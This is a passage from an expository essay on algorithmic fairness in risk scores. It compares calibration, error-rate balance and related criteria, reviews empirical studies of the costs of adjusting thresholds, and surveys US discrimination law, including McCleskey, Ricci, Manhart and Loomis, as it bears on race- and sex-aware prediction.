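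Unequal ratios are of limited use as a warning because they occur almost everywhere, since base rates almost always differ, and they don't show what is wrong. PATTERN's false positive rates had the same limitation. Equal ratios would not be reassuring either, because two faults can offset each other. An agency should therefore test its scores and records directly, whatever the ratio is. The ratio is more useful for deciding which checks to do first, because a large gap means that many people in one group will suffer if the data turn out to be wrong.

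Hellman also responds to those who defend detention by its benefits to the defendant's own community. The legal scholar Aziz Huq proposes judging a risk tool by its overall costs and benefits for a racial minority, including crime victims. Hellman imagines an exam that wrongly gives many well-prepared men a C. Unprepared men who never took it then face less competition for jobs. She expects everyone to agree that this benefit does not make the exam fair to the men who took it. If she is right, a community's gain in safety may be a reason to detain people, but it does not rebut a complaint that the score treated some defendants unfairly compared with others.

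### Criteria that keep part of both standards

Castro, in *Just Machines*, rejects both calibration and error-rate balance as tests of fairness. He argues that each captures only the equal and impartial application of rules, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding wrongful bias. Other philosophers have looked for a criterion that keeps something from both.

Beigang (2023), in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, compares matched people from the two groups who are similar in every respect except group membership. If the two risk levels in the worked example capture every relevant difference, matching keeps 300 people at 60% risk and 400 at 20% from each group. In both matched groups, the high-risk label is right 60% of the time, the false positive rate is 27.3% and the false negative rate is 30.8%. Both standards therefore hold, although nobody's label has changed. PATTERN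 would fail this kind of comparison, because black and white men with the same points reoffended at different rates.

Matching removes the part of the gap that comes from differences in recorded risk, which is the part the critics object to. It also requires a decision about which differences to match on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a bank that refuses a black applicant because of low income. If income is separate from race, a white applicant with a higher income is not a match. But some scholars think economic disadvantage is part of what race is in the United States, so in their view matching on income conceals the effect of race.

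Benjamin Eva's criterion, base-rate tracking, requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates, so a score may treat one group as riskier only to the extent that it is. A score that is 10 points too high for everyone passes, but one that is 10 points too high only for women fails. A score can also pass and still sort people badly within a group. Giving everyone in group A a score of 44% leaves the group's average unchanged, so the score still passes, as it did under calibration in the previous section.

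The impossibility theorem also applies to base-rate tracking. The short proof in the first section assumes only that the difference between the groups' average scores equals the difference between their base rates, which is what base-rate tracking requires. Nielsen and Stewart report this result from earlier work that Stewart co-wrote, and so they propose something weaker.

They assume that fairness requires error-rate balance, in the sense of equal average scores across groups among people with the same outcome, and ask how much of calibration is compatible with it. Their criterion, spanning, requires each group's base rate to lie between the lowest and highest scores in that group. For example, a score fails if a group has a base rate of 25% and all its members score above 25%. Every calibrated score passes, because its average within each group equals the group's base rate, and an average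 always lies between the lowest and highest values.

Nielsen and Stewart prove with small examples that spanning and error-rate balance can both hold when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. In the simplest example, one of the three people in the first group has the outcome, as do two of the three in the second. Everyone with the outcome has a score of 2/3 and everyone without it has a score of 1/3. These scores separate the people perfectly, so a developer who could produce them could replace them with 1 and 0, which makes the example less encouraging than it looks. Lippert-Rasmussen's hiring committee is a more realistic example. It had the same error rates for each sex, although far more of the men were qualified. If a positive verdict counts as a score of 1 and a negative verdict as 0, the committee satisfies both criteria.

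But any yes-or-no label satisfies spanning as long as each group has at least one person with each label. Nielsen and Stewart admit that a developer could pass the test by giving one member of each group a score of 0 and another a score of 1. They reply that spanning is only one necessary condition, and that a developer who also had to equalise error rates would need to know who has the outcome to be sure this trick would work. That answers the worry about cheating, but spanning still preserves very little of what makes calibration useful to someone reading a score. The hiring committee's positive verdicts were right much less often for women than for men, so an employer who relied on them without knowing this would badly misjudge the women.

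## What happens when error rates are equalised

An agency that wants equal error rates can set a different threshold for each group, use a lottery to decide who gets the label, or do both. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, showed how to do this while keeping the label as accurate as equal error rates allow. Their method changes only how the agency turns the score into a label. It needs each person's score and group, plus past outcomes to set the thresholds.

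### Thresholds and lotteries

Separate thresholds are enough to equalise one error rate if the score has many levels. Lowering a group's threshold raises its false positive rate and reduces its false negative rate, so the agency can move one group's threshold until the chosen rate matches. Equalising both rates is harder because each threshold gives a group one pair of error rates, and two groups may have no useful pair in common. The agency can then pick two thresholds for a group, label everyone above the higher one, and draw lots to decide which people between the two to label.

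The worked example has only two scores, so even one rate takes a lottery. The table compares the original label with three adjustments.

| | Single threshold | A's FPR lowered to B's | B's FPR raised to A's | Both rates equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk labels in A | 600 | 247 | 600 | 476 |
| High-risk labels in B | 300 | 300 | 514 | 439 |
| FPR, A / B | 42.9% / 17.6% | 17.6% / 17.6% | 42.9% / 42.9% | 34.0% / 34.0% |
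| FNR, A / B | 18.2% / 43.8% | 66.3% / 43.8% | 18.2% / 30.4% | 35.1% / 35.1% |
| False positives, both groups | 360 | 219 | 531 | 422 |
| False negatives, both groups | 220 | 432 | 177 | 266 |

The last column shows the fewest errors that any label based on these scores can make when both error rates are equal across the groups. Errors still rise from 580 to 688. In group A, 124 people with a 60% risk are not labelled, while 139 people in group B with a 20% risk are. Predictive parity is also lost, because the label is now correct for 60% of the people labelled in A and 47% of those labelled in B.

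Lowering A's false positive rate to B's spares 141 people in A a mistaken label, but the agency misses 212 more people who go on to have the outcome. This is worthwhile only if a mistaken label is more than 1.5 times as bad as a missed outcome. The formula that defenders use to derive a single threshold would then put it above 60% for everyone, which would remove the label from the 300 people in B as well. Raising B's rate to A's adds 171 mistaken labels and catches 43 more outcomes, which is worthwhile only if a missed outcome is more than four times as bad as a mistaken label. The formula would then put the threshold below 20%, and the 400 people in A with that risk should get the label too. So unless errors are worse for one group, the harm they do is no reason to equalise the rates, and the reason has to be that the inequality between the groups is itself unfair.

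The reason the groups differ also affects whether the adjustment looks like a correction. Hardt and colleagues describe two cases. In the first, the most accurate score combines a person's race with a relevant fact, such as a driving record, and equalising the error rates removes race from the score. In the second, loan repayment depends only on wealth, which differs by race. The most accurate score uses wealth alone, and equalising the error rates means adjusting it by race. Most people would call the first adjustment the removal of bias and the second a form of affirmative action. But Hardt and colleagues chose the numbers so that scores, outcomes and groups have identical statistics in both cases, so no test based on those three can distinguish the cases.

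### Keeping the score calibrated

In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) examined how far an agency can equalise error rates between groups while keeping its scores calibrated. They measured error rates by average scores, as in the impossibility theorem, and proved that a calibrated score can usually equalise at most one of the two error rates, or one weighted combination of them.

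If no one can improve the scores of the group with the higher error rate, the only way to equalise error rates is to make the other group's scores less accurate. The agency picks some of that group's members at random and replaces their scores with the group's base rate. The scores stay calibrated, and the group's error rate rises toward the other group's. Pleiss and colleagues proved that no calibrated method reaches equality with fewer errors, but they call the result unsatisfactory. It leaves one group worse off and ignores what the agency knows about the people it randomly selected.

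Sometimes even this is impossible. In the worked example, people without the outcome have an average score of 37.1% in A and 27.1% in B. If the agency discarded all its information about people in B and gave each of them a score of 32%, the average for those without the outcome would rise only to 32%, still below A's 37.1%. Pleiss and colleagues found the same problem with COMPAS, where replacing every white defendant's score with the white base rate would not have raised white defendants' false positive rate to that of black defendants.

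They had more success on two other datasets. In predicting income, they equalised false negative rates between men and women and kept the scores calibrated, but the gap in false positive rates widened. In predicting heart disease in middle-aged and older adults, they counted a missed case as three times as bad as a false alarm. The adjustment did little harm there because the two groups' weighted error rates were already close.

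### Estimates of the cost

The best-known estimate for criminal justice comes from Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*. They first proved that the safest way to equalise false positive rates is to set a separate risk threshold for each group. Suppose that, within one group, a court detains someone with a 20% risk while releasing people with a 60% risk. It could release the first person and detain two of the others without changing the false positive rate, because the release removes 0.8 expected false positives and each new detention adds 0.4. The expected number of crimes prevented would rise from 0.2 to 1.2.

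They then built their own model of the risk of a new arrest for a violent crime within two years, using 3,377 black and white defendants from ProPublica's Broward County data. The model did not use race and was slightly more accurate than COMPAS. Every rule they compared detained 30% of defendants, and they averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data. Among defendants with no new violent arrest, a single threshold would detain 32% of those who were black and 14% of those who were white. Equalising these rates would raise violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 7%. About four of every 100 defendants, or 14% of those detained, would be people whom the single threshold would have released, jailed in place of four riskier defendants.

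A rule that detained the same share of each race would have worse effects, with 9% more violent crime and 17% of detainees at low risk. Mayson mistakenly attributes the 17% figure to a rule that equalises false positive rates. All of these estimates rely on arrests, and the sample may overstate the base rates because it has a fault like the one Barenstein found in ProPublica's.

The costs can be larger in lending. Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 credit scores from 2003 and counted people as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months. They imagined a lender who profits from a loan only if the borrower's chance of avoiding default is above 82%.

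| Lending rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for all races | 99.3% |
| Same approval rate among people who would not default | 92.8% |
| Both error rates equal | 80.2% |
| Same approval rate for each race | 69.8% |

Equalising the second error rate costs so much because the scores were more accurate for white borrowers than for others. The lender can match both rates only by deciding as poorly about everyone as it does about the group whose defaults are hardest to predict.

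In *Accuracy and Fairness for Juvenile Justice Risk Assessments* (2019), the statistician Richard Berk tried several adjustments on juvenile records, and Mayson reports some of the results. A version built only for accuracy had a false positive rate of 28% for black juveniles and 16% for white ones. Berk then equalised the ratio of false positives to false negatives, which Hellman proposed as a warning sign. Both false positive rates fell, to 22% and 8%, but the gap between them grew from 12 to 14 percentage points. When he instead required predictions of rearrest to be equally common in each race, black juveniles had a lower false positive rate than white juveniles (4% against 9%) but a higher false negative rate (50% against 40%). Equalising one measure is therefore likely to change others, sometimes for the worse. Berk concludes that statisticians can describe these trade-offs but that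 choosing among them is a matter for law and politics.

### Who bears the added errors

Mayson argues that an adjustment may leave the group it is meant to help with more errors. In Berk's data, 140 of every 1,000 black juveniles and 40 of every 1,000 white juveniles were rearrested for a violent crime. Mayson supposes that an agency has equalised error rates for both races, at 10% for false positives and 80% for false negatives.

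| Per 1,000 juveniles | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 86 | 96 |
| False negatives | 112 | 32 |
| All errors | 198 | 128 |

Equal rates therefore produce many more errors about black juveniles. If most violent crime occurs within racial groups, as Mayson assumes, black communities also suffer most of the crimes the agency failed to predict. In a second example, a false positive rate of 40% and a false negative rate of 10% produce fewer errors per 1,000 black juveniles (358 against 388). But if twice as many black juveniles pass through the system, the total number of errors about them is still much higher (716 against 388).

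The base rates in these examples are real, but the error rates are invented, and Mayson claims only that such an outcome is possible. Mayson also compares black communities with white communities after error rates are equalised, but to learn whether equalising hurts black communities, we need to compare their position before and after it. A group that is twice as large would probably have more errors under a single threshold too. Adding the two kinds of error together also treats a needless detention and a missed crime as equally bad, which many critics of detention would deny.

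In the worked example, when the agency lowers A's false positive rate to B's, errors about people in A rise from 320 to 391, because missed outcomes increase by more than mistaken labels fall. If the victims also live in A, that community could be worse off overall. Whether it is depends on how its members weigh a needless detention against a crime, and they may reasonably disagree with the agency.

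### When the cost is small

Not every adjustment is expensive. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four programmes with more eligible people or cases than they could reach:

- mental health outreach for 500 people at risk of returning to jail in Johnson County, Kansas;
- safety inspections of apartment buildings in San José, California;
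- support for 10,000 students at risk of dropping out of school in El Salvador;
- help for 1,000 classroom projects at risk of missing their target on an American crowdfunding site.

The work on the first three programmes grew out of projects with the agencies concerned, and the fourth used public data. For each programme, Rodolfa and colleagues measured the share of people in need whom it would reach (1 minus the false negative rate). Before any adjustment, this share would have been 40% to 100% higher for white people than for black people in the Kansas programme. They used past records to set a separate threshold for each group, then tested the thresholds on later records. The disparities shrank substantially, and in Kansas the black and white shares became almost equal. The share of selected cases that truly needed help changed by at most one percentage point in each of the four programmes.

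The loss from an adjustment depends on how many people it replaces and how much their risk differs from that of their replacements. Suppose an adjustment gives 50 of a programme's 500 places to different people. If the people who lose their places have a 55% risk and their replacements a 50% risk, the programme reaches 2.5 fewer people in need on average, or 0.5% of its places. If the risks are 60% and 20%, it reaches 20 fewer, or 4%. The adjustment in the worked example causes a large loss because nobody there has a risk between 20% and 60%.

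Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that they lost little accuracy because places were scarce. With few places, the threshold is high, and people just above and just below it are likely to be in need. They expect larger losses where a programme has more places or where the data predict much less well for one group. Scarcity also makes a given ratio between groups easier to correct. Suppose a programme reaches 6% of those in need in one group and 3% in another. The first share is twice the second, but the false negative rates are 94% and 97%, and moving a few places closes the gap.

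These results do not contradict the Broward estimates. Rodolfa and colleagues studied programmes that provide help and equalised only false negative rates, whereas the Broward study equalised false positive rates with 30% of defendants in jail. Together, the studies show that theory alone cannot determine the size of the trade-off, and that an agency should estimate it from its own records before ruling out an adjustment.

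Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that error rates need not match exactly, since in practice a gap of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points in false positive rates may be acceptable. They show that, once small gaps are allowed, many possible ways of labelling people nearly achieve equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates and predictive parity together, even when base rates differ moderately. Experiments on five real datasets supported this, and the three were often easier to achieve together when there were fewer places to allocate.

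The worked example shows that error rates can meet such a tolerance while large problems remain. Suppose the agency labels only 220 of the 600 people at 60% risk in group A and 186 of the 300 in group B. In both groups, 60% of the people labelled have the outcome. The false positive rates are 15.7% and 10.9%, and the false negative rates are 70.0% and 65.1%, so every gap is under five points. But the agency now misses about two thirds of the people who have the outcome. A person at 60% risk also has a 37% chance of being labelled in A and a 62% chance in B, so the objection that people at equal risk are treated differently still applies. When rates are low, a gap of a few points can also mean that one group's rate is several times the other's. Bell and colleagues are right that an exact match is rarely necessary, but whether a five-point gap is small depends on how many people it affects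 and what happens to them.

### Starting from calibrated scores

A single threshold on a calibrated score usually produces labels without predictive parity, which is a problem for the formal equality defence itself. In *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, Benger and Ligett (2026) give an exact method for finding the most accurate labels that meet a strict version of predictive parity. Under this version, people with the same label must have the outcome equally often in each group, whether the label is high or low risk. The method uses only scores and group membership and, like the method of Hardt and colleagues, may draw lots among people with the same score.

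An agency committed to predictive parity can also search among the labels that satisfy it for the one closest to error-rate balance. Benger and Ligett report that this label is often nearly as accurate as the best one, so the agency may still be able to reduce the imbalance somewhat.

How much room there is follows from the definitions. Write h for the share of people labelled high risk who have the outcome, and l for the share of people labelled low risk who do. If both are the same in each group, then:

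gap in false positive rates = (1 − h)(1 − l)/(h − l) × [1/(1 − base rate of A) − 1/(1 − base rate of B)]

In the worked example, h is 60% and l is 20%, so the first factor is 0.8. The second is 0.315, which makes the gap 25 percentage points. The base rates fix the second factor, so an agency can narrow the gap only by making the label more informative, which means raising h or lowering l. It can't do either with these two scores, so the original label already has the smallest gap that predictive parity allows. If better data raised h to 80% and reduced l to 10%, the gap would fall to 8 points.

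### Making predictions worse for everyone

Philosophers call it "levelling down" when equality is achieved by making some people worse off and nobody better off. The calibrated method of Pleiss and colleagues is a clear example, because it withholds information about one group, which increases both kinds of error about its members and leaves the other group's scores unchanged. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) concludes that neither group would prefer the result, since one is indifferent and the other has lost accuracy. If equal error rates mattered for their own sake, this change would be good in some respect, which is hard to believe.

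But the objection applies only to some ways of equalising error rates. Lowering A's false positive rate to B's spares 141 people a mistaken label, though it harms whoever suffers from the outcomes that are then missed. Supporters of equal error rates can also accept a limit, such as a ban on making predictions worse for one group when nobody else gains. The objection is strongest when an agency can equalise error rates only by discarding information.

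Hardt and colleagues argue that equalising error rates can encourage better prediction, which is a reason to do it even if equality has no value in itself. A lender under a single threshold has little incentive to study a small group whose good borrowers are hard to identify, because refusing them costs it little. If the lender must approve the same share of good borrowers in every group, poor prediction reduces its profits, which gives it a reason to collect better data. This argument is persuasive for lending but weaker for courts, because a court's poor predictions mostly harm defendants and crime victims rather than the court's own budget.

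### Better prediction and milder decisions

Both sides accept making predictions more accurate for the group that bears more errors. Hardt and colleagues want developers to adjust thresholds only when they can no longer improve the data, and Pleiss and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about COMPAS. Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who are sympathetic to a single threshold, also recommend collecting more data.

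In the earlier example of employers' reports, A's false positive rate stayed above B's when the agency had better evidence about both groups. If the agency gathered the reports for group A alone, A's rate would fall below B's, and no labels in B would change. The agency would miss 20 more people who have the outcome, far fewer than the 212 it would miss by lowering A's rate with a lottery. People in B could then fairly ask the agency to gather reports for them too.

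Such information may not exist, and using the existing data differently for each group may not help. Rodolfa and colleagues tried choosing the most accurate model for each group separately and found no gain over a single model with adjusted thresholds. For Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of the Kansas data, the separate models were worse at removing the disparity, probably because the group was too small to show reliably which model was best. When they resampled the data to raise the Hispanic share above 20%, the two approaches performed about equally well. Collecting more data also burdens people, who may have to give a court or welfare agency more details of their lives.

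When prediction cannot improve, an agency can make its mistakes less harmful. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest raising the threshold for everyone, or replacing jail with community supervision. Mayson describes a New York programme that releases defendants who would otherwise be in jail, supervises them lightly, and offers them social services and court reminders. From July to September 2018, 85% to 92% of participants in each borough appeared in court, and at least 90% avoided a new felony arrest. Without a comparison group, these figures cannot show that the programme reduced risk, but they suggest that many people whom a court would have detained can safely go home.

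## Discrimination law in the United States

An American court or employer that set a different risk threshold for each race to equalise error rates would probably be breaking the law. American judges agree with the formal equality defence on this point, but they are more suspicious than many of its defenders about using race and sex to make predictions, even accurate ones. Since 1971, a separate doctrine called disparate impact has also allowed challenges to some practices that treat everyone alike, although the federal government has been withdrawing its support for it since April 2025.

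### Disparate treatment and the choice of comparison

Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. The Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause restricts its use by government bodies, including courts and public hospitals. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids it in employment. Title VI of the same act forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, and other statutes cover lenders and landlords.

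In *City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985), the Supreme Court described equal protection as essentially a direction that "all persons similarly situated should be treated alike". This restates Aristotle's principle and, like it, does not specify which similarities matter. Employment cases are somewhat more specific. A worker without direct evidence of prejudice usually names a comparator, a colleague of another race or sex who was similar in every respect relevant to the decision but was treated better. The employer must then give a lawful reason, which the worker can try to show is a pretext.

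Courts compare people by what the decision-maker knew at the time. If a black defendant in Broward County who did not reoffend pointed to white defendants who also did not reoffend but had lower scores, a judge would want to know whether they had all given the same answers and had the same record. If they had, COMPAS would have given them the same score, because it did not use race. ProPublica compared people whose later conduct was the same, so its comparison is of little use in a disparate-treatment claim. Mayson likewise holds that an eventual outcome cannot make two people alike when an official scores them.

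When a government classifies people by race, courts apply strict scrutiny. The government must show that its use of race is narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose, and it usually fails. Courts apply a less demanding test to classifications by sex, which must be substantially related to an important purpose.

### Why unequal error rates are hard to challenge

A rule that doesn't mention race violates the Constitution only if officials adopted it for a discriminatory purpose. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), black applicants to the police force in Washington, D.C. failed a test of verbal skills about four times as often as white applicants. The Supreme Court upheld the test because nobody had shown that the city used it to exclude them. The justices worried that a rule against unequal effects would cast doubt on many tax, welfare and licensing laws that weigh more heavily on poor people.

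Knowing that a policy will harm a group is not enough to show discriminatory purpose. Massachusetts gave veterans preference for civil service jobs when more than 98% of its veterans were men. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld the preference, holding that proof of discriminatory purpose requires showing that legislators acted at least partly "because of" the harm to women, not merely "in spite of" it. Under this test, an agency does not show a discriminatory purpose just by continuing to use a tool whose unequal error rates it publishes every year.

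The hardest case for critics of risk scores is *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987). Warren McCleskey, a black man sentenced to death in Georgia for killing a white police officer, relied on a study of more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases. After allowing for 39 non-racial factors, the researchers found that the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white as when the victim was black. The Court assumed that the study was valid but ruled against him by five votes to four, because he had not proved that anyone in his case acted with a discriminatory purpose. Justice Lewis Powell, who wrote the majority opinion, later told his biographer that he would change his vote.

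McCleskey lost despite his statistics, so a claim based only on a gap in false positive rates is unlikely to succeed. McCleskey at least argued that race influenced the decisions, whereas a calibrated score's error rates can differ between groups without any such influence, as Hedden's coins show. Statistics can still support other evidence of discriminatory purpose. For example, the redlining bank that scored applicants by zip code would have trouble explaining why it ignored their income even though doing so lost it money.

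None of this amounts to a ruling that unequal error rates are fair. Powell wrote that arguments like McCleskey's were best presented to legislatures. The purpose requirement also protects miscalibrated scores, which defenders of equal treatment should dislike. A black prisoner who brought a constitutional claim over PATTERN's miscalibration would have to prove that officials chose the points at least partly because they would disadvantage black men. So judges have made neither calibration nor error-rate balance a constitutional requirement.

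### Separate thresholds for separate groups

In the 1980s, many state employment offices converted applicants' scores on a federal aptitude test into percentiles within their own racial group. Employers therefore received different scores for a black applicant and a white applicant who had the same number of right answers. Congress ended the practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, under which employers may not "adjust the scores of, use different cutoff scores for", or otherwise alter the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

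The ban covers both moving one group's threshold and adding points to its scores, with no exception for changes that make the scores more accurate. If a hiring test understated how well women would do the job, as COMPAS overstates women's risk, an employer who added points to every woman's score would seem to violate the ban. Congress did not define "employment related tests", so it is debatable whether a score that software computes from a CV is one.

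Judges have not always read the ban literally. The FBI required male trainees to do 30 push-ups and female trainees to do 14. Jay Bauer, who did 29, sued. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), a federal appeals court held that different standards can be lawful if they reflect physiological differences and are equally hard for each sex to meet. That reasoning would be difficult to extend to race or to predictions of misconduct.

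*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) shows what can happen when an employer reacts to a disparity after testing people. The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, held an examination for promotion to lieutenant, with these results:

| | Took the exam | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43 | 25 | 58% |
| Black | 19 | 6 | 32% |
| Hispanic | 15 | 3 | 20% |

When New Haven gave its firefighters an exam for promotion to lieutenant, the ten candidates eligible for the eight vacancies were all white. Fearing a lawsuit from black and Hispanic firefighters, the city discarded the results of this exam and of a similar one for captains. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them five to four in Ricci v. DeStefano (2009). It held that the city had acted because of race, which Title VII allows only if an employer has a "strong basis in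 evidence" for thinking it would otherwise be liable. But the Court added that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. This suggests that the developer of a risk score has more freedom before anyone receives a score than afterwards.

A public agency that set thresholds by race would also face strict scrutiny. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had discriminated unlawfully by considering applicants' race. It objected that the universities' aims were too vague for a court to measure, that race counted against some applicants, and that the programmes relied on stereotypes and had no end date. An agency that equalised false positive rates would have a measurable aim, but race would still count against some people. In the worked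 example, anyone in group B with a 60% risk could say that the agency would, on average, have treated them better if they had belonged to group A.

### Accurate predictions about groups

The law looks much like the defence until race or sex is used in estimating risk. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the department had required female employees to pay 14.84% more into its pension fund than comparable men, because women live longer on average and so collect more. The Supreme Court accepted that the difference in longevity was real but held the practice unlawful. It reasoned that Title VII's focus is "fairness to individuals rather than fairness to classes", and that many women do not live as long as the average man.

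Someone who defends equal treatment of equal risk could have defended the department in *Manhart*, because it charged each person according to its best estimate of what that person would cost. The strongest form of the defence allows such estimates to take group membership into account, but *Manhart* forbids employers to take sex into account. The Court compared a woman with an otherwise identical man, not with a man of the same expected lifespan. It also noted that group insurance routinely charges people of unequal risk the same amount, and that nobody considers this inherently unfair.

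In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down as unconstitutional an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state had defended the law with figures showing that police had arrested 2% of men and 0.18% of women aged 18 to 20 for drink-driving. Although the men's arrest rate was about 11 times the women's, the Court found that a 2% rate made the link between being male and drink-driving far too weak to justify treating all young men as likely offenders.

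The Court has been stricter still about race. In *Buck v. Davis* (2017), a psychologist had testified at the sentencing of Duane Buck, a black man convicted of murder in Texas, that being black made a person statistically more likely to be violent. Buck's own lawyer had called the witness. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the law punishes people for what they do and not for who they are, and the Court found that the lawyer had failed to represent Buck competently, without requiring proof that the statistic was false.

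The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted sex as an input to a risk score in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors had linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting, and he pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The trial judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores in ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision. Loomis argued that the sentence violated due process because the tool's formula was secret, the tool relied on data about groups, and the version Wisconsin used took sex into account.

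On the use of sex, the court in *Loomis* reasoned that men and women reoffend at different rates, so a tool that ignored sex would misclassify both. It held that if including sex made the score more accurate, doing so served both defendants and the state and was not discriminatory. That is close to the argument that failed in *Manhart*. But Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim, and the court found no proof that the trial judge had relied on his sex. The ruling therefore does not establish that sex-specific scores would survive the test in *Craig v. Boren*, and its reasoning about accuracy cannot be extended to race.

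The court also ruled that judges may not use a COMPAS score to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that they must give other reasons for the sentence. Reports that contain a score have to warn judges that the formula is secret, that the score describes groups of offenders and not the individual, that some studies have found it labels minority defendants high risk disproportionately often, and that nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population. The warnings don't explain how much to discount a particular score. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

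### Disparate impact, step by step

Disparate impact is closer to the critics' concerns because it covers practices that burden one group more than others, even unintentionally. The Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company had required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with performance in the jobs, and both excluded black workers disproportionately. The Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991.

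A disparate-impact claim has up to three steps. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the rest of the executive branch, sets them out in its opinion *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), then criticizes how regulators apply them.

First, the worker has to show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The usual test is the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. If one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate, regulators generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact. This is a rule of thumb, and courts also consider whether the difference could be due to chance.

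The rule compares how often people are selected, whether or not the selections are right. The table shows the results for several cases, on the assumption that an employer hires everyone labelled low-risk in the worked example and everyone whose coin is predicted to land heads in Hedden's rooms.

| | Lower selection rate | Higher selection rate | Ratio | Error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 40% (A) | 70% (B) | 57% | unequal |
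| New Haven lieutenants' exam | 32% (black) | 58% (white) | 54% | unknown |
| Lippert-Rasmussen's hiring committee | 13% (women) | 39% (men) | 34% | equal |
| Hedden's rooms | 50% (B) | 60% (A) | 83% | unequal |

The hiring committee fails the test badly even though its error rates are equal, while Hedden's method passes with unequal error rates. Showing that a score has unequal error rates therefore does not complete the first step, and a developer who equalises them may still have to justify a disparity.

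The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". For a test, this normally means showing that scores are associated with job performance, so accuracy matters. The Uniform Guidelines also describe a test as potentially unfair when one group scores lower without a matching difference in job performance. This is much closer to the standard of the formal equality defence than to error-rate balance.

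If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win at the third step by identifying an equally effective practice that causes less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt. This step suits statistical models because developers can often build several that perform about equally well. Rodolfa and colleagues reduced disparities with little loss of accuracy, but they used a separate threshold for each group, which the 1991 ban would forbid in hiring. An employer would have to reduce the disparity another way, for instance by choosing different inputs or a better target variable for the model.

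Disparate-impact law has never covered every use of risk scores. The Supreme Court extended it to housing in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), but no general statute lets a defendant challenge a sentence or bail decision on disparate-impact grounds. State courts and prisons that receive federal grants fell under agencies' Title VI rules instead. Title VI does not cover federal prisons, which use the PATTERN risk tool, because it applies to recipients of federal money, not to federal agencies' own programmes.

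### How much a developer may take race into account

In *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice* (2019), the legal scholar Aziz Huq argues that constitutional doctrine is badly suited to judging risk scores and does not settle which measure of fairness matters. Judges look for a discriminatory purpose or an explicit classification by race, and a race-blind tool built in good faith has neither, whatever its calibration or error rates.

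Many computer scientists have concluded that developers may not consider race at all. Hellman disagrees. She distinguishes setting different thresholds for each race from using different "tracks" within a model, in which race determines how much weight other facts deserve, such as unstable housing in her example. In her view, some racial classifications are not disparate treatment, particularly when they only supply information or don't rest on a generalisation about a race, and so do not trigger strict scrutiny.

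Hellman's argument is plausible for data collection but less secure for separate racial tracks. The kind of tool she describes would give a white defendant in unstable housing a higher score than a black defendant with the same housing and record. In *Manhart*, the Court asked whether the employer would have treated the person differently but for that person's sex. The white defendant could likewise say that his score would have been lower but for his race. Hellman could answer that the tool draws no conclusion from race alone, but the defendant would still be worse off because of his race.

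In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Pauline Kim argues more broadly that courts should first ask whether a given use of race is discrimination at all. Other scholars had defended race-aware models as affirmative action, which puts them under strict scrutiny from the start. Police routinely use race in descriptions of suspects, and courts have allowed employers to seek more diverse pools of applicants. A developer who collects more data because black people are poorly represented, or who replaces a badly chosen target variable, has considered race without preferring any individual because of it. Kim accepts that some strategies are probably unlawful, and considers it unclear whether a model may lawfully use race when making predictions.

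Her argument relies on the fact that developers make many choices when building a model, and several models may predict equally well while disagreeing about particular people. No single model is the correct one, so nobody is entitled to the result that another model would have given. This argument is persuasive before an agency puts a model into use, but less so once people have received their scores, as the New Haven firefighters had.

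The Office of Legal Counsel takes a much stricter view, that even race-neutral choices are intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance. If that is right, choosing whichever of two equally accurate models has the smaller racial disparity would be suspect, and so would much of what Kim defends. But the office relies partly on Justice Samuel Alito's 2024 dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to review a selective Virginia high school's race-neutral admissions policy, which a federal appeals court had upheld.

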